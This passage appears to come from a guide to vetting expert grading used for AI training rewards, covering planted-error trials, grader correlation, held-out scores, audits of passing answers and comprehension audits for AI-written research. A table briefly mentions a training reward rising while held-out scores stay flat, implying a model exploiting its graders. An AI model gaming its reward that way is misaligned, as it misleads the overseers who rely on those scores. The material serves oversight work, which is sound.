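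Supplying the missing information comes first because it costs the least and doesn't increase the number of correct answers rejected. Once the records are attached, paying for the pharmacist is the next best use of the budget, at about $500 per wrong answer removed.

Whether a physician should rule on the pharmacist's objections depends on what is at stake. The physician's rulings save 820 correct answers and let through 197 wrong ones, a ratio of roughly four to one. The organiser should probably let the pharmacist's objection stand for dangerous drug combinations, while the physician can decide on minor omissions. A physician who must check each objection against a reference may do better than the radiologists did.

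### An order of work

For most projects, the following order makes sense.

1. **Measure.** Run a planted-error trial, with some errors taken from optimised answers, to find out which errors pass and why.
2. **Fix missing information.** Give graders the records, sources and time that the trial shows they need.
3. **Automate what experts can specify.** Start with the errors that experts often pass.
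4. **Add a different kind of grader.** Choose someone who catches errors that the present graders miss, and decide who settles disagreements.
5. **Rotate and audit.** Spread the training verdicts over several graders, and have others check samples of passing answers for as long as training continues.

Measuring how often experts miss the same errors comes first because it can prevent a much larger waste. In the medical example, a second physician costs $180,000 and removes 630 wrong answers if the two physicians' misses are independent, but only 270 if the second also misses 70% of the errors the first misses. To find out which is closer, the organiser could plant 333 errors, of which the first physician would pass about 100, and give those 100 to the second. This would estimate the share of the first physician's misses that the second also misses to within about 9 percentage points. The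 readings would cost about $11,000, and writing the errors would cost another $17,000 at half an hour each.

Another order is better in several situations. If an exact check already exists, as with answer keys in school mathematics, the organiser should run it first and use the trial only for errors that get past it. If patients or customers are already relying on the answers, the organiser should have a second reader check the most dangerous answers without waiting for a trial. If training has already begun, audits come first, because the model may be learning from bad verdicts every day.

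Rotation should get higher priority when the model usually fails and the pool has several qualified people, since random assignment needs no extra readings. The organiser can drop it if nobody will train on the grades or use them to select answers. Whatever the order of priority, the organiser should set aside the held-out graders before training starts.

### What to ask for before accepting a grading process

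A reviewer deciding whether someone else's grading is sound should ask for results that could have come out badly, because the number of experts and their qualifications are not enough to show that it is.

| Ask to see | What it should contain | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates on optimised answers | Counts and intervals for each kind of error in the current model's answers, with false rejections alongside | One pooled rate, or errors collected only before training |
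| Correlation between graders | How often graders miss the same errors, and how many wrong answers pass under the actual voting rule | Only a figure for how often graders agree |
| Held-out scores over training | Scores at each checkpoint beside the training reward, and a record of who gave them | The reward keeps rising while held-out scores stay flat or fall |
| Audits of passing answers | A random sample, the time spent on each answer, and the number found wrong | The audit covered only answers that a filter had flagged |
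| Decisions that followed | The rule for pausing training, written beforehand, and any occasion when it applied | Bad results never changed anything |

Agreement between graders is the figure most likely to mislead, because it can't show how often both graders were wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues report that pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time and that an AI grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Comparing the two rates is useful for judging whether the AI grader behaves like an expert.

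A missing item does not prove that the grading is bad. For example, a small project may have too few graders to hold any back. When an item is missing, the reviewer can accept the process for a narrower purpose, such as comparing two finished models, but refuse it as a source of training rewards.

### When human checking no longer keeps up

Expert time limits how much work people can check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out this limit from the figures in *GDPval*, where an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. If an expert reviews every result, even an AI that works instantly can make the expert at most 3.7 times as productive. To go faster, the expert has to review more quickly or leave some of the work unchecked.

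The same thing can happen gradually in expert grading. Ten graders who each work 30 hours a week can judge 1,200 answers a week at 15 minutes each. If the training team asks for 3,000, the graders have six minutes per answer, and they may keep returning verdicts without really following the work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a test for this in AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or software and questions the people responsible for it, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people get too little notice to catch up on work they never understood, and can't use AI to produce their answers. Between them, they must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They don't have to explain why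 a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully do.

The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release products and must withdraw the affected ones. The results have no consequences for individual staff, who might otherwise hide what they don't know.

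A fairly small number of random audits can detect widespread problems. If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. Auditors need 45 audits for even a 90% chance when only 5% fails, so they also need warning signs to help them choose what to audit.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for one such sign in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Comment rates would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. The decline suggests that reviewers' attention is spread more thinly, but they can understand code without commenting on it, and private companies may work differently.

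Nobody has tried the audits yet. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. Auditors would spend most of their hours following the company's research, studying the work they have chosen and preparing questions, and few in the meeting itself. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors find no gaps in the staff's understanding, this could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect that they don't.

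An auditor could pick accepted answers at random and ask the grader to explain, without AI help, why each is correct, which step it depends on most and how they checked that step. At an assumed 20 minutes each, 22 interviews would take a little over seven hours. If a grader can't explain a verdict, the organiser can stop using that person's verdicts on similar questions until someone else has regraded a sample.

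One failure is weak evidence that human checking as a whole has fallen behind. Even three failures in 22 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 35%. The organiser should therefore decide in advance what failure rate, over how many interviews, will lead them to use fewer answers in training. Asking graders to work faster would make the problem worse.

A grader can also understand an answer and still be wrong about it. Bodkin and colleagues' grading rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so these interviews can't replace planted errors. But the organiser can plant test cases in the interviews too, by sometimes asking graders to defend a colleague's verdict on an answer they have only skimmed. If the auditor can't tell these cases from the others, a run of passes is very little evidence that the graders understood the answers.
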